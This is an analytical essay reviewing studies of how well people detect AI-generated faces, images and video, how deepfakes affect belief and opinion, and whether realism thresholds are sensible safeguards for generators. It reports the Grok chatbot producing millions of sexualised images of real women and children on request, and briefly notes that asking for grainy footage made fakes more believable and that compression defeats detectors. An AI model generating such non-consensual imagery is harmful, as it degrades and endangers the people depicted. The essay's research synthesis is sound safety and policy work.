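Much of the early research used faces from generative adversarial networks (GANs), in which one neural network produces faces and another tries to tell them from photographs. Training the two against each other makes the faces more convincing. In 2022 Nightingale and Farid asked 315 people to sort 128 faces into photographs and images made by a GAN called StyleGAN2. The Decoder reported that they were right about 48% of the time. Frank and colleagues (2023) surveyed more than 3,000 people for *A Representative Study on Human Detection of Artificially Generated Media Across Countries*. Participants also scored below 50% on images and took most of the samples for human-made.

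People still mistake StyleGAN2 faces for real ones. In *Is this real?*, Pehlivanoglu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) showed 2,203 undergraduates 200 faces each, half of them synthetic, after removing any with visible flaws. The students had to look at each face for at least three seconds before rating it from 1 (fake) to 10 (real). They recognised 67% of the real faces but only 31% of the synthetic ones, or 49% overall. On average, they rated the synthetic faces slightly more real (6.89) than the photographs (6.77).

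The better of two detection algorithms got 97% of the same faces right, and the other got 79%. So the synthetic faces differed from photographs in consistent ways, but people either didn't notice the differences or didn't know they were signs of a synthetic face.

People judge synthetic faces to be real more often than they do real faces, an effect Miller and colleagues call "AI hyperrealism". Gray, Davis and colleagues (2025) summarise the proposed explanation in *Training human super-recognizers’ detection and discrimination of AI-generated faces*. Most people's features are close to average, and a GAN exaggerates this pattern as it learns. Its faces are therefore more average than real ones, which makes them seem familiar, and people mistake familiarity for authenticity.

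Gray and colleagues found the same effect with the newer StyleGAN3. Untrained adults from an online panel identified 31% of the synthetic faces, and their sensitivity (d′) was −0.49, well below the zero expected from guessing. Another group, shown a real and a synthetic face side by side, picked the fake only 42% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. Both groups evidently perceived some difference between the faces but misinterpreted it.

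Knowing what someone looks like doesn't necessarily help people spot a fake either. *AI-generated images of familiar faces are indistinguishable from real photographs* reports that people could not tell ChatGPT's pictures of celebrities from photographs. The paper suggests that the most famous people may be the easiest to fake, because the model was probably trained on more pictures of them.

### Tests with a wider range of images

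In *As Good as a Coin Toss*, Cooke and colleagues showed 1,276 people a mixture of real and synthetic media meant to resemble an ordinary news feed. The fakes were of kinds that anyone could make with public tools at the time. Participants were right 49.4% of the time on images and 50.7% on silent video. Across all media, including audio, they correctly judged 64.6% of authentic items but only 38.8% of those with synthetic content.

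Players scored higher in "Real or Not", an online game used by Microsoft researchers. In *How good are humans at detecting AI-generated images?*, Roca, Cintron Roman and colleagues (2025) analysed about 287,000 judgements that more than 12,500 players made in early August 2024. The game drew on 350 real images and about 700 AI-generated ones from DALL·E 3, Midjourney, Stable Diffusion and other systems, deliberately including both flawed and convincing images. Players were right 62% of the time, but about two-thirds of the images they saw were synthetic, so answering "AI" every time would have scored about 67%.

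Kamali and colleagues reported much better performance. In the main phase of their experiment, people correctly identified 76% of AI-generated images and 74% of real photographs. These figures exclude pictures that more than 90% of participants got right. The researchers had also tried to make the test hard by choosing 450 of the most convincing images from over 3,000 they made with Midjourney, Firefly and Stable Diffusion. Even so, they struggled to avoid visible mistakes, especially in images other than portraits.

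Several smaller studies found scores closer to chance. The 165 users in *We are not able to identify AI-generated images* scored 54% on deliberately difficult images.

 

Guarnera, Zangara and colleagues report scores between 47% and 55% in *A (Mid)Journey Through Reality*. In *What you see is not what you get anymore*, Högemann, Betke and Thomas (2025) tested 104 German-speaking adults on images of landscapes, buildings and interiors without people. Participants identified 63.7% of the AI images overall, but only 29% of those from one generator, FLUX.1-dev. The 29% figure comes from five pictures, so it may reflect those pictures more than the generator.

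### Video

In their second study, Pehlivanoglu and colleagues showed 1,901 students 70 ten-second clips of people talking, half of them deepfakes. The students identified 50% of the fakes and recognized 75% of the real clips as real, so they were right 63% of the time. The two detection algorithms were right 49% and 39% of the time. This reverses the result for faces, but it isn't good evidence that people are naturally better than algorithms at judging video, because the deepfakes came from an old collection, largely of face swaps, that neither algorithm had been trained on.

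Modern generators create the whole scene. For *DF26*, Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues (2026) used seven recent generators to make fake clips of people speaking to a camera, at a podium or in a studio. An estimated 118 students judged muted five-second clips, which they could replay up to ten times. They identified 52.6% of the new fakes and accepted 76.0% of the matching real clips as real. The same students identified 74.5% of the fakes in CelebDF++, a collection of face swaps and animated faces.

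Shykula and colleagues are too pessimistic in describing the students' 52.6% detection rate for fake clips as barely above chance. The students called 24% of the real clips fake, so if they had been unable to tell the two apart, they would have called about 24% of the fakes fake. They identified more than twice that share, and their average accuracy across real and fake clips was about 64%.

Students did no better than chance on one generator, LTX 2.3, which animated the first frame of each real video. They caught only 27 of the 107 LTX clips they judged, or 25.2%, almost exactly the rate at which they called real clips fake. The table compares the generators. Its Elo scores are quality ratings from the testing company Artificial Analysis, and higher is better.

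| Generator | Elo score | Fakes caught, made from text | Fakes caught, made from a real frame |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok Imagine 1.0 | 1,221 | 76.5% | Not tested |
| Veo 3.1 | 1,213 | 47.5% | Not tested |
| Kling 3.0 | 1,212 | 58.5% | Not tested |
| Wan 2.6 | 1,185 | 75.2% | Not tested |
| LTX 2.3 | 1,120 | 45.4% | 25.2% |
| Wan 2.2 | 1,106 | 52.1% | 33.6% |
| HunyuanVideo 1.5 | 1,016 | 42.7% | 46.0% |

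Among videos generated from text, people found the top-rated generator's easiest to identify as fake and the lowest-rated generator's hardest. Each percentage comes from about 100 to 130 judgements, so small differences mean little, but the gap between 76.5% and 42.7% is too large to dismiss. For LTX and Wan 2.2, starting from a real frame made the fakes much harder to spot. This somewhat supports OpenAI's practice of restricting uploaded photographs of people more tightly than text prompts.

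Two studies from November 2026 also found modest accuracy. In *Synthetic Realities*, Sarfraz, Mubashar Karim and Kim (2026) used 18 real clips and 18 synthetic ones from Veo 3, LTX Video and Wan VACE, and participants were right 60% of the time. In *Reality Perception Gap*, Liu, Luan and colleagues (2026) showed 212 undergraduates and 13 AI specialists 22 clips, compressed to mimic reposting. Viewers correctly identified 44.5% of the fakes and 66.9% of the real clips. The specialists did no better than the undergraduates, though 13 people are too few to settle whether expertise helps.

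### Why do the results conflict?

The table below shows both kinds of error side by side to make the studies easier to compare. The d′ values are calculated from the two percentages in each row, so they are rougher than values computed separately for each participant.

| Study and material | Fakes caught | Real items accepted | Approximate d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pehlivanoglu and colleagues, StyleGAN2 faces | 31% | 67% | −0.1 |
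| Cooke and colleagues, all media | 38.8% | 64.6% | 0.1 |
| Liu and colleagues, compressed video | 44.5% | 66.9% | 0.3 |
| Roca and colleagues, mixed images | 63% | about 60% | 0.6 |
| Pehlivanoglu and colleagues, older deepfake video | 50% | 75% | 0.7 |
| Shykula and colleagues, recent video | 52.6% | 76.0% | 0.8 |
| Kamali and colleagues, images of people | 76% | 74% | 1.3 |

How researchers select their fakes probably explains much of the spread in results. Kamali and colleagues measured this effect by generating 482 new images from the prompts behind 39 of their chosen images, without picking the best. The chosen images were harder to identify than 84% of the new ones. Someone who sets out to deceive will also pick their best attempts, so tests that use selected images are closer to deliberate deception, while tests that use unselected images are closer to the AI images people post casually.

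In *Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?* (2026), three reviewers each judged 16,038 synthetic videos of crisis events, and all three labelled 1,080 of them real. Two more reviewers then checked those 1,080, and both accepted 633 as real. If every video had been equally convincing and the reviewers' errors independent, both would have accepted only about 180. Some videos were therefore consistently more deceptive than others. The 633 made up about 4% of the total, so a forger who could recognise such videos would need roughly 25 attempts to get one.

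The studies disagree most obviously about faces. Cooke and colleagues' participants did worst on human faces, at 46.6%, and best on landscapes, at 54.7%. Roca and colleagues found that players did best on images of people and worst on natural and urban landscapes. Participants in Lu and colleagues' *Seeing is not always believing* (2023) also did better on people than on landscapes, and were right 61.3% of the time overall.

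Both teams attribute their result to humans' special ability to process faces. Roca and colleagues suggest that this ability helps us notice abnormalities, while Cooke and colleagues suggest that we see a face as a whole and therefore miss its flaws. Because face processing can be used to explain either result, it explains little without a separate test.

I think the kind of face matters more. The Microsoft game included GAN faces, and players identified fewer than half of them correctly, even though people were the easiest category overall. A tightly cropped GAN portrait shows no hands and little background, so there are fewer places for visible errors. Among Kamali and colleagues' images of people, participants caught 72.7% of AI portraits and 77.2% of AI full-body images. This can't be the whole explanation, because Cooke and colleagues still found faces harder after controlling for the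 model.

Landscape scores can also be low because people distrust real landscapes. In Sarfraz and colleagues' study, participants often mistook real nature clips for AI-generated ones. The three images that Microsoft's players got wrong most often were all real photographs. Only 12.6% of answers were correct for the hardest one, which showed American troops in Afghanistan in odd light, with helicopter blades that seemed frozen in the air.

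Viewing time also affects accuracy. Kamali and colleagues randomly varied how long people saw each image. Participants identified 72% of AI images after one second, 77% after five and 82% after twenty. The share of AI images that people identified less than half the time fell from 43% at one second to 17% at twenty. Extra time helps most when the image contains a visible error, such as a tennis racket with slack strings. The students in Pehlivanoglu and colleagues' study could look at the GAN faces for as long as they liked, but this didn't help them.

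The same seems to be true of side-by-side comparisons. In Scientific American's *Are You Better Than a Machine at Spotting a Deepfake?*, the researcher Matthew Groh describes an experiment in which people picked the deepfake from a pair of videos about 80% of the time. On a similar task with StyleGAN3 faces, Gray and colleagues' untrained adults were right 42% of the time. Sound can help a little. Cooke and colleagues showed the same 30 videos with and without sound, and accuracy was 55.9% with it and 50.7% without it.

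Knowing that a test contains fakes also makes people suspicious. Kamali and colleagues' participants initially called 63% of images fake, although the bias shrank after a few images. People scrolling through a feed have less reason to be suspicious and may not look for long, so they could easily do worse. But they can also read the caption, check who posted the item, and see whether other people are calling it fake. Cooke and colleagues removed these clues to isolate what people can perceive. Their 51% figure therefore estimates how well people judge media by looking and listening, not how often they are deceived in everyday life.

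### Does poor footage hide the flaws?

Blur and compression can hide mistakes that would reveal a fake video, even though they make it look less like a good recording. Similarly, OpenAI's testers made a more believable picture of an arrest by asking for grainy security footage.

The Microsoft game produced similar results. Roca and colleagues found that the AI images players missed most often scored lower on nearly all their measures of image quality than the ones players caught most often. Players seemed to associate AI with a polished studio look, and the most successful fakes looked realistic but not professional. Högemann and colleagues' participants likewise often described newer AI images as "too perfect". The Microsoft finding is only a correlation, however, and Roca and colleagues weren't sure that viewers could see all the differences they measured.

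Liu and colleagues' study is less conclusive about people than it first appears. They compressed each clip between 1 and 20 times, using settings they had measured on platforms such as WhatsApp, TikTok and X. They describe the low resolution of crime and war footage as "natural camouflage" against both people and software, but the viewers never judged the uncompressed clips, so we can't tell how much compression lowered their score. The researchers also cropped some clips and changed the speed of others to remove clues that people might use.

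The effect on software is much clearer. One of the best detectors, WaveRep, relies on faint traces that a generator leaves in the pixels. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, its score fell from 0.93 to about 0.5 within five rounds of compression. A platform can therefore become unable to detect a fake just because people have reposted it a few times.

If low-quality footage does deceive people better, sharpness and detail are the wrong test of realism. Real footage of a riot or an air strike is often poor in quality, so a fake can be too and still convince people.

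### Can people learn to do better?

Gray and colleagues tested whether a five-minute lesson helps people spot synthetic faces. They pointed out typical mistakes, such as a tooth in the exact middle of the mouth, and then gave participants ten practice faces with feedback. They also tested super-recognisers, people with an exceptional ability to recognise faces. The trained and untrained groups contained different people.

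| Group | Synthetic faces caught, untrained / trained | d′, untrained / trained |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary adults | 31% / 51% | −0.49 / −0.07 |
| Super-recognisers | 41% / 64% | 0.02 / 0.74 |

Training raised ordinary adults' scores from 31% to 51%, about chance level. Part of that rise came from a greater willingness to call any face fake. Super-recognisers improved by about as much and ended up clearly better than chance, though still far from reliable. In Nightingale and Farid's earlier study, a trained group got 59% right, compared with 48% for an untrained group. This kind of training depends on generators continuing to make visible mistakes, so it will probably need frequent updates.

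General familiarity with synthetic media doesn't seem to help. In Cooke and colleagues' study, people who called themselves highly familiar with it scored 51.9%, and those unfamiliar with it scored 51.1%. Högemann and colleagues found signs that more experienced people may be overconfident. Software can help only if people know when to ignore it, but Guarnera and colleagues found that participants often changed their answers to match an algorithm's suggestion even when it was wrong.

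### What happens to a realism rule at chance level?

A realism threshold assumes that more realistic fakes are more believable, which is reasonable when comparing a cartoon with a photograph but not once people can no longer tell fakes from the real thing. In the DF26 study, students accepted as real about 75% of the clips that LTX 2.3 made from real frames and 76% of the real clips. Better rendering could hardly have raised the first figure, because the students rejected real clips about as often as these fakes.

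Suppose someone uses LTX to make two clips that look equally genuine, one of a stranger recommending a houseplant and another of a finance minister announcing that the banks will close tomorrow. The second could start a bank run. A realism threshold would treat the two clips identically, and so would a sliding scale, since both are already at the top. To judge which is riskier, a regulator would have to look at who appears in the clip, what they say and where people will see it.

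When people do worse than chance at telling synthetic faces from real ones, more realistic faces can be less deceptive. If people take GAN faces for real because they are more average than real faces, a generator that matched real faces more closely would produce less average faces, and fewer people would be fooled. A rule that tightened with realism would then be stricter on the less deceptive faces.

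Rules for whole models have a similar problem. A regulator who measured realism by Elo score would be strictest on Grok Imagine and most lenient on HunyuanVideo, but students recognized 76.5% of Grok Imagine's clips as synthetic and only 42.7% of HunyuanVideo's. An average detection rate would be a better measure, but it would still understate the risk from people who generate many clips and post only the most convincing one.

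Many synthetic images are still less convincing than real ones. When participants in a study by Kamali and colleagues had twenty seconds to look, they identified 83% of the AI images at least half the time. Realism can therefore still separate obvious fakes from convincing ones, and a realism threshold could reasonably exempt output that almost nobody would mistake for a recording. But realism can't rank the outputs that people already accept as readily as real images or video.

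## Does a more realistic fake do more harm?

A fake can fool people without doing much damage. In Justice Everywhere's *The First Week I Fell for Political Deepfakes Twice*, a contributor describes mistaking a fake photograph of Donald Trump using a walker for a real one. The picture fitted other reports about Trump's health, so the contributor thought briefly about Trump's hypocrisy and kept scrolling. Being fooled had no discernible effect on the contributor's behaviour.

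Tightening safeguards as output becomes more realistic makes sense only if more realistic fakes tend to do more harm. In fraud they probably do. In experiments with political content, video makes people somewhat more likely to believe that something happened, but it changes their opinions much less, and text often deceives them about as well. Some sexual images and propaganda do harm even when everyone knows they are fake.

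### Recordings as evidence

The main argument for treating realism as a sign of danger is that people use recordings to settle disputes. The philosopher Regina Rini calls recordings "epistemic backstops". We learn most things from what other people tell us, and people have more reason to be honest when a recording could prove them wrong. Convincing deepfakes weaken that incentive.

Don Fallis, another philosopher, argues that how much information we get from a video depends on how much more likely we would be to see it if the event had happened than if it hadn't. In an invented example, footage of a bribe surfaces for 10% of ministers who took one, and a convincing fake surfaces for 0.1% of honest ministers. The footage is then 100 times as likely if the minister is guilty. Someone who had put the chance of guilt at 10% should now put it at about 92%. If convincing fakes surface for 5% of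 honest ministers, the footage is only twice as likely if the minister is guilty, and the same person should put the chance at about 18%. Realism matters here because viewers can ignore a fake they recognise.

Sorell (2022), in *Deepfakes and political misinformation in US elections*, disputes both accounts. Sorell doubts that recordings have a special role in backing up testimony, and argues that deepfakes are one source of misinformation among many and don't override all other evidence. In the example, bank records could settle the matter regardless of how reliable the footage is. Sorell also thinks that a political deepfake needs good timing and enough attention from a distracted public to succeed, and making it more realistic doesn't provide either of these.

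A fraud victim may have less time to look for other evidence. In early 2024 an employee in the Hong Kong office of Arup, a British engineering company, received a message, supposedly from the chief financial officer, about a secret transaction. The employee suspected a scam, but then joined a video call and saw deepfakes of the finance chief and several colleagues. The employee made 15 transfers totalling about HK$200 million (US$25 million) and discovered the fraud only after contacting head office.

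The written message hadn't been enough, so the video evidently mattered, and an obviously fake finance chief would not have worked. But the fraud also depended on secrecy, apparent seniority and the presence of familiar colleagues. A call to head office before the first transfer would probably have stopped it, however realistic the video was.

### Does video deceive or persuade people more than text?

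Barari, Lucas and Munger (2025), in *Political Deepfakes Are as Credible as Other Fake Media*, tested whether video is an unusually effective way to spread a political lie. In fall 2020 they showed Americans a news feed of real stories about the Democratic presidential primary. Some participants' feeds also included an invented scandal about Elizabeth Warren, presented as a deepfake video, fake audio, text or a comedy skit by an obvious impersonator. According to Washington University in St. Louis' *Political deepfake videos no more deceptive than other fake news, research finds*, 42% of participants believed the video, 44% the audio and 42% the text.

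The skit is the closest thing in this experiment to a stylised version. Nieman Lab, using slightly different figures from an early draft, reports that 47% of participants believed the deepfake and 30% believed the skit, so making the performance obvious reduced belief considerably. But 43% believed the text, which had no realistic face or voice. A rule against realistic video would help if it pushed people towards making skits, but would do little if they wrote false headlines instead.

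The draft also reports how warmly participants felt towards Warren on a scale from 0 to 100. The deepfake lowered her rating by 4.5 points compared with seeing no scandal, and by 2.9 points compared with reading the text. The researchers called the difference from text "demonstrably null", but a p-value of 0.06 doesn't show that there was no difference. Taken at face value, the figures imply that text lowered her rating by about 1.6 points, so the experiment can't rule out that video did nearly three times as much damage.

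In a second task, participants tried to identify deepfakes in a set of news videos. Only 21% correctly judged a fake clip of Hillary Clinton making an uncontroversial point about her opponent's tax plan, while 89% correctly judged one of Trump announcing his resignation. The more sensational a deepfake was, the more likely people were to recognise it. This limits the harm, because the most believable lies are often the least consequential.

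In *The (minimal) persuasive advantage of political video over text*, Wittenberg, Tappin and colleagues (2021) distinguished between believing that something happened and being persuaded by it. The study had 7,609 American participants and used 72 genuine clips, mostly political advertisements. For each message, participants watched the video, read a detailed transcript or saw nothing. The table shows how much more effective video was than the transcript, in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how widely people's answers vary.

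| Outcome | Political advertisements | Covid-19 clips |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that the events took place | 0.26 SD | 0.28 SD |
| Agreement with the message | 0.08 SD | 0.11 SD |
| Willingness to share it | 0.08 SD | 0.08 SD |

Video increased both belief and agreement, but its effect on belief was about three times as large. Across the 72 messages, the largest effect on agreement was smaller than the smallest effect on belief.

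Because these clips were genuine, and no fake can look more real than a genuine recording, the results also suggest the most that a deepfake of similar material could gain from better rendering. The material was fairly tame, though. Hearing Bernie Sanders call for free public college tells most Americans little new about him, but a convincing video of him taking a bribe could greatly change their opinion of him.

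#### Crude edits and homemade deepfakes

*Beyond Credibility* (Weikmann, Egelhofer and Lecheler, 2025) compared ways of faking a video. The researchers showed 802 Austrians a post about Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission. One group saw a genuine interview clip with an accurate caption. The others saw a caption claiming that she welcomed only Christian refugees from Ukraine, above one of three videos: the same genuine clip, a crude edit that added audio from other interviews, or a deepfake in which she said that Christian refugees were particularly welcome. The researchers made the deepfake with a phone app and a voice imitator.

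The table compares each version with the genuine post. The numbers are Cohen's d, the difference between two groups in standard deviations, and an asterisk marks a statistically significant difference. The opinion figures for the first two rows are rough estimates from the group averages.

| Version | Loss of credibility | Increase in false belief about her refugee policy | Fall in opinion of her |
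|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine clip, false caption | 0.26 | 0.23 | 0.12 |
| Crude edit | 0.31* | 0.44* | 0.18 |
| Deepfake | 0.63* | 0.30* | 0.30* |

Participants found the deepfake the least credible version, yet it was the only one that significantly damaged their opinion of von der Leyen. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that a fake does harm only if people believe it. One possible explanation is that the deepfake showed her making the offensive statement in a single continuous speech. But the deepfake and the crude edit didn't differ significantly in their effect on opinion, so we shouldn't conclude that deepfakes damage reputations more than splicing does. The crude edit also produced at least as much false belief, which suggests that a forger doesn't need sophisticated tools to mislead people.

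*An Average Joe, a Laptop, and a Dream* (2025) found something similar with homemade deepfakes, testing 443 people with video, synthetic audio and text. The deepfakes gave some participants false memories of invented political scandals, and in some cases reduced their stated intention to vote for the politician involved by up to 20%. But they weren't consistently more effective than simple text.

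#### Comparing images by how realistic they look

All these experiments compare one medium or technique with another, but Guo, Zhong and Hu (2025) studied realism itself in *People are more susceptible to misinformation with realistic AI-synthesized images*. Their 212 American participants rated 20 AI images for realism, then saw each one with a false headline and later rated how much they believed it. For each extra point of realism on a scale from 0 to 10, belief was 0.36 points higher on a scale of the same length.

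Participants rated an image's realism before they saw its headline, so a plausible headline couldn't have raised the rating. The researchers also accounted for how surprising people found each image. But they didn't make more and less realistic versions of the same picture, so some other feature of the convincing images may have made their headlines believable. They used headlines about animals, accidents and natural disasters to avoid existing political loyalties.

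Corrections worked equally well however realistic the image was. After participants learned which headlines were false, their average belief in those headlines fell from 4.1 to 2.1, and the realism of the image no longer predicted belief. If that holds outside the laboratory, most of the extra harm from a realistic fake happens before people see a correction.

Guo and colleagues chose only images that imitated photographs. Research on deepfakes has mostly neglected the comparison that matters most for a realism rule, between a photorealistic political image and a cartoon making the same false claim. The Warren skit suggests that an obvious performance is less believable, but an actor in a kitchen is still much closer to a recording than a cartoon is. Fewer people would presumably take a cartoon for evidence, but it is much less clear how much smaller the damage to the politician's reputation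 would be.

### Do labels work on convincing fakes?

A visible label could make even a perfect deepfake harmless as evidence if viewers ignored anything labelled as fake. Clark and Lewandowsky (2026), in *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, tested whether they do in three experiments. They made videos in which a fictional official admitted taking a bribe and a fictional vegan influencer confessed to eating meat. Before watching, participants saw a warning that the video was a deepfake, a general warning that deepfakes exist, or no warning.

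The researchers also filmed real versions with actors and put the same warning on some of them. The table shows the percentage of participants who thought the person was guilty and cited the video as a reason.

| Video | No warning | General warning | Warning that this video is a deepfake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bribe, deepfake | 86.5% | 62.5% | 47.1% |
| Bribe, real recording | 89.7% | 82.1% | 65.8% |
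| Eating meat, deepfake | 87.5% | Not tested | 56.0% |
| Eating meat, real recording | 83.3% | Not tested | 78.9% |

The specific warning helped, but about half of those who saw it still relied on the deepfake. In a control group that watched the bribe video with the incriminating words drowned out, only 10% thought the official was guilty because of the video. On a seven-point scale of guilt, the warning removed just over 60% of the deepfake's effect.

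Some participants didn't believe the warning, but that explains only part of the result. In each experiment, 45% to 54% of those who saw a warning and agreed that the video was fake still judged the person guilty because of the video.

The real recordings with a false warning show how a label might work on a flawless deepfake. Without a warning, the real and fake versions were about equally convincing. With one, 66% of viewers relied on the real bribe video, compared with 47% for the deepfake, and the gap was slightly larger for the meat confession. Most participants who recognised a labelled deepfake mentioned something in the video itself, such as a visual defect. Visible flaws may therefore make a label more believable, so labels may work less well as fakes improve.

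In the meat experiment, the researchers told viewers that the real recording was a deepfake. The warning barely changed how fake it seemed, and viewers still leaned towards thinking it was genuine. They were right, but viewers of a flawless deepfake would have no better reason to accept a true warning.

This comparison needs a larger test. Clark and Lewandowsky didn't preregister a hypothesis about it, each group had only 34 to 60 people, and the effect of warnings didn't differ significantly between the real and fake bribe videos. The fictional setting may also have inflated the results. Participants judging whether an invented official was guilty might reasonably have answered according to the story, in which the video was the only evidence. People might treat a labelled video of a real politician differently.

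Research on other fakes gives mixed support for labels. Petrova (2026), in *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations even when viewers realize they are fake*, describes a study in which manipulated clips reduced support for politicians even among viewers who suspected a fake, and fact-checks didn't fully repair the damage. *Deepfake Labels Restore Reality, Especially for Those Who Dislike the Speaker* (2024) reports a more favourable result for labels, particularly among viewers who disliked the person shown. Labels are worth having, but a platform can't assume that they prevent all the harm from a convincing deepfake.

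### Harm when nobody is deceived

In late December 2025, users of the social network X began posting real photographs of women and children and asking Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, to remove their clothes, add a bikini or put them in a sexual position. Grok's public account posted the results. Conger, Freedman and Thompson reported in *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (2026) that it had shared at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women.

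The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a British nonprofit, made a broader estimate that included men and children, using a random sample of 20,000 of the roughly 4.6 million images that Grok generated over 11 days. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reports that 12,995 images in the sample, or 65%, were sexualised, which implies about 3 million in total. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* adds that an estimated 23,000 of these showed children. The estimate of 23,000 is based on only about 100 images in the sample, so chance alone could make it wrong by about a fifth in either direction.

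X restricted the feature on January 14, although according to Engadget the separate Grok app reportedly continued to undress real people.

Few people who saw these images in the original threads could have thought the women had posed for them, because the request was public and the chatbot's name was on the answer. A "made with AI" label would have given most viewers no new information.

Philosophers give different reasons why this can still wrong someone. Adrienne de Ruiter argues that our face and voice are so closely tied to our identity that we have a moral claim against others using them to portray us in ways we would reject. Deception can make a deepfake worse, but for de Ruiter the distinctive wrong is the unwanted portrayal. Kirkpatrick similarly argues that a deepfake takes away its subject's authority over their own image. Keith Raymond Harris focuses more on the audience, arguing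 that a deepfake can lead viewers to associate someone with what it shows, even if they know the person never did it.

Harris's account fits the von der Leyen experiment, where a video that people found hard to believe still lowered their opinion of her. It would also explain why a woman might reasonably worry about her colleagues seeing an obviously fake sexual image of her, since it could affect how they look at her even if they don't believe it.

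#### Does realism make this worse?

A more realistic fake probably does more harm, but nobody has good measurements. A photorealistic sexual image looks like a view of the person's body, while a crude sketch leaves viewers to imagine more of it. If Harris is right about associations, the more vivid image should create stronger ones. De Ruiter, too, frames the right to protection in terms of hyper-realistic representations. A photorealistic image can also become deceptive later, if someone saves it from the thread and sends it to the subject's employer without explanation.

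A drawing can humiliate a schoolgirl if her classmates recognise her. Once the likeness is good enough for that, more realistic skin may add little to the harm. Experiments on belief can't settle this because they measure opinions of politicians and invented characters, not the distress of people shown in sexual images.

The answer affects how much a realism rule could achieve. With the harm model's invented figures, switching to a stylised sexual image removed less than a quarter of the harm. If the switch also halved the harm done when everyone knows the image is fake, it would remove about 60%. The remaining 40% or so would still be more than the woman in the picture should be expected to accept.

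A photorealism rule would have blocked most of what Grok's users were doing, since they were editing photographs. But it would have worked only because those images also showed real people who hadn't consented, and users could still have asked for naked cartoons of the same people. The main change in December was easier access, not greater realism. Skilled editors had been able to make convincing fake nudes for years, but Grok let anyone on X make one with a short message and published it immediately, averaging about 190 sexualised images a minute.

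#### Propaganda that doesn't pretend to be real

Political images can also have an effect without deceiving anyone. Tech Policy Press' *Scrutinizing the many faces of political deepfakes* describes an analysis that found most of the political deepfakes in a database weren't meant to mislead viewers. Some were absurd satire, some promoted a cause, and many were made to improve a candidate's reputation.

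*AI images of people* describes invented women in camouflage whose pictures attract large audiences and help create an idealised image of Trump, even among viewers who know the women don't exist. Daniel Schiff, a researcher quoted in the article, said, "We are blending the lines between political cartoons and reality." Realism may help such images by making them more attractive, but a heroic painting can also flatter a leader. If a democracy considers such flattery ordinary political persuasion, it has little reason to restrict photorealistic images more tightly, except where people are likely to believe them.

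### Genuine footage with a false caption

Much visual disinformation uses no synthetic footage. For example, someone captions a genuine video of one war as footage of another, or cuts a sentence out of an interview. Weikmann and colleagues cite studies of fact-checks on Covid-19 and Russia's war against Ukraine in which most of the misleading images were relabelled or edited in simple ways. They conclude that genuine material in a false context is the most common kind of visual disinformation, followed by crude edits and then deepfakes.

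Fact-checkers choose what to investigate, so their archives are not an exact record of what people see online. The studies also predate the most recent image and video generators, and the proportion of AI fakes may have risen since. But writing a false caption is still free and instant, and people who have never used an AI model can do it.

Genuine footage is already fully photorealistic, so measuring realism can't separate its honest uses from its dishonest ones. It doesn't pass through a generator's safeguards, AI detectors should pass it, and even provenance metadata may correctly show that a camera recorded it. Participants in the von der Leyen experiment found the miscaptioned clip more credible than the deepfake, by 0.39 standard deviations, although the deepfake created more false belief.

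Tighter limits on AI video could push some people back to the older method of putting false captions on real footage. The limits would still be worthwhile for false claims that have no suitable footage, such as a finance minister announcing a bank closure that never happened. They would achieve much less for false claims about riots, bombings or floods, because plenty of footage of real ones is already online.

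### Real recordings dismissed as fake

Realistic fakes can also do harm by giving people an excuse to reject genuine recordings. Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2024), in *The Liar's Dividend*, tested whether the excuse works. In five experiments, more than 15,000 American adults saw reports of real scandals over politicians' offensive or embarrassing remarks. Some then read a statement from the politician falsely dismissing the story as misinformation or a deepfake. One kind of statement stressed how hard it is to know what is true, and another blamed political opponents.

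When participants had only read about the scandal, these lies raised support for the politician by 0.17 to 0.21 standard deviations. In one experiment, the share who opposed the politician fell from 44% to between 32% and 34%. When participants had watched a video of the scandal, the lies raised support in only one of four tests. Most people evidently trusted the recording more than the denial.

That one success came in November 2022, when the politician blamed opponents. The same strategy had failed against video in February 2021. Between the two experiments, the share of participants who had never heard of deepfakes fell from 22% to 8%, so people may have become more willing to accept the excuse. But the later experiment came just after an election, when partisan feeling may have been stronger, and the researchers couldn't separate the two explanations.

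*Deepfake! A Liar's Dividend for Audiovisual Material* (Grohmann, Halle and Appel, 2026) found that falsely calling a real video a deepfake did help the politician shown in it. In early 2024, 182 people in Germany, mostly students, watched real footage of an American state politician slurring a speech. They then read either an apology or a false claim that the video was a deepfake. Those who read the false claim rated the politician's leadership 1.2 points higher on a seven-point scale than those who read the apology, and were more likely to think that someone had manipulated the video.

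Comparing the lie with an apology makes this result look more alarming than it is. An apology accepts responsibility, so it may lower a politician's rating no matter how realistic deepfakes have become. The researchers attributed only 0.2 of the 1.2 points to greater suspicion of the video. In their video tests, Schiff and colleagues compared the lie with silence, which is a fairer way to measure what a politician gains from lying.

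Warnings about deepfakes can increase this kind of doubt. In Clark and Lewandowsky's bribery experiment, people who watched a real video rated the official's guilt on a scale from −3 to 3. Reminding them that deepfakes exist lowered the average rating from 2.18 to 1.49, but did not make them more likely to call the video a deepfake.

Cristian Vaccari and Andrew Chadwick found a similar effect when they showed participants three cuts of a fake video of Barack Obama insulting Trump (Chadwick 2020, *Deepfakes and Disinformation*). The full version revealed how the makers had faked it, while the other two hid the deception. According to Good Authority's *Deepfakes are here*, the two deceptive cuts were no more likely than the full version to convince people that Obama had said the words, but they left many more viewers unsure whether the video was real.

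Political loyalty affects who benefits from such doubt. In Barari and colleagues' second task, 50% of Republicans but 20% of Democrats accepted as real a genuine video of Obama seeming to offer Russia's president flexibility after an election. Partisans were more likely to reject real videos that embarrassed their own side, but Republicans and Democrats differed much less in how they judged deepfakes.

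A realism threshold is poorly suited to stopping politicians from dismissing genuine recordings as fake. A lying politician can rely on voters knowing that somebody could have faked the recording. Voters will still know this if one company refuses to generate realistic fakes of politicians while other tools allow it. Making it easier to prove that a recording is genuine would address the lie more directly.

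### Is realism still a useful early warning?

Defenders of realism rules can accept most of this evidence and reply that a safeguard doesn't have to track harm perfectly. When a model makes a video of an executive, the developer can check whether it looks real, even though it can't yet know whether the video is for a training course or a fraud. The check takes so little computation that the developer can run it on every output, before any damage is done.

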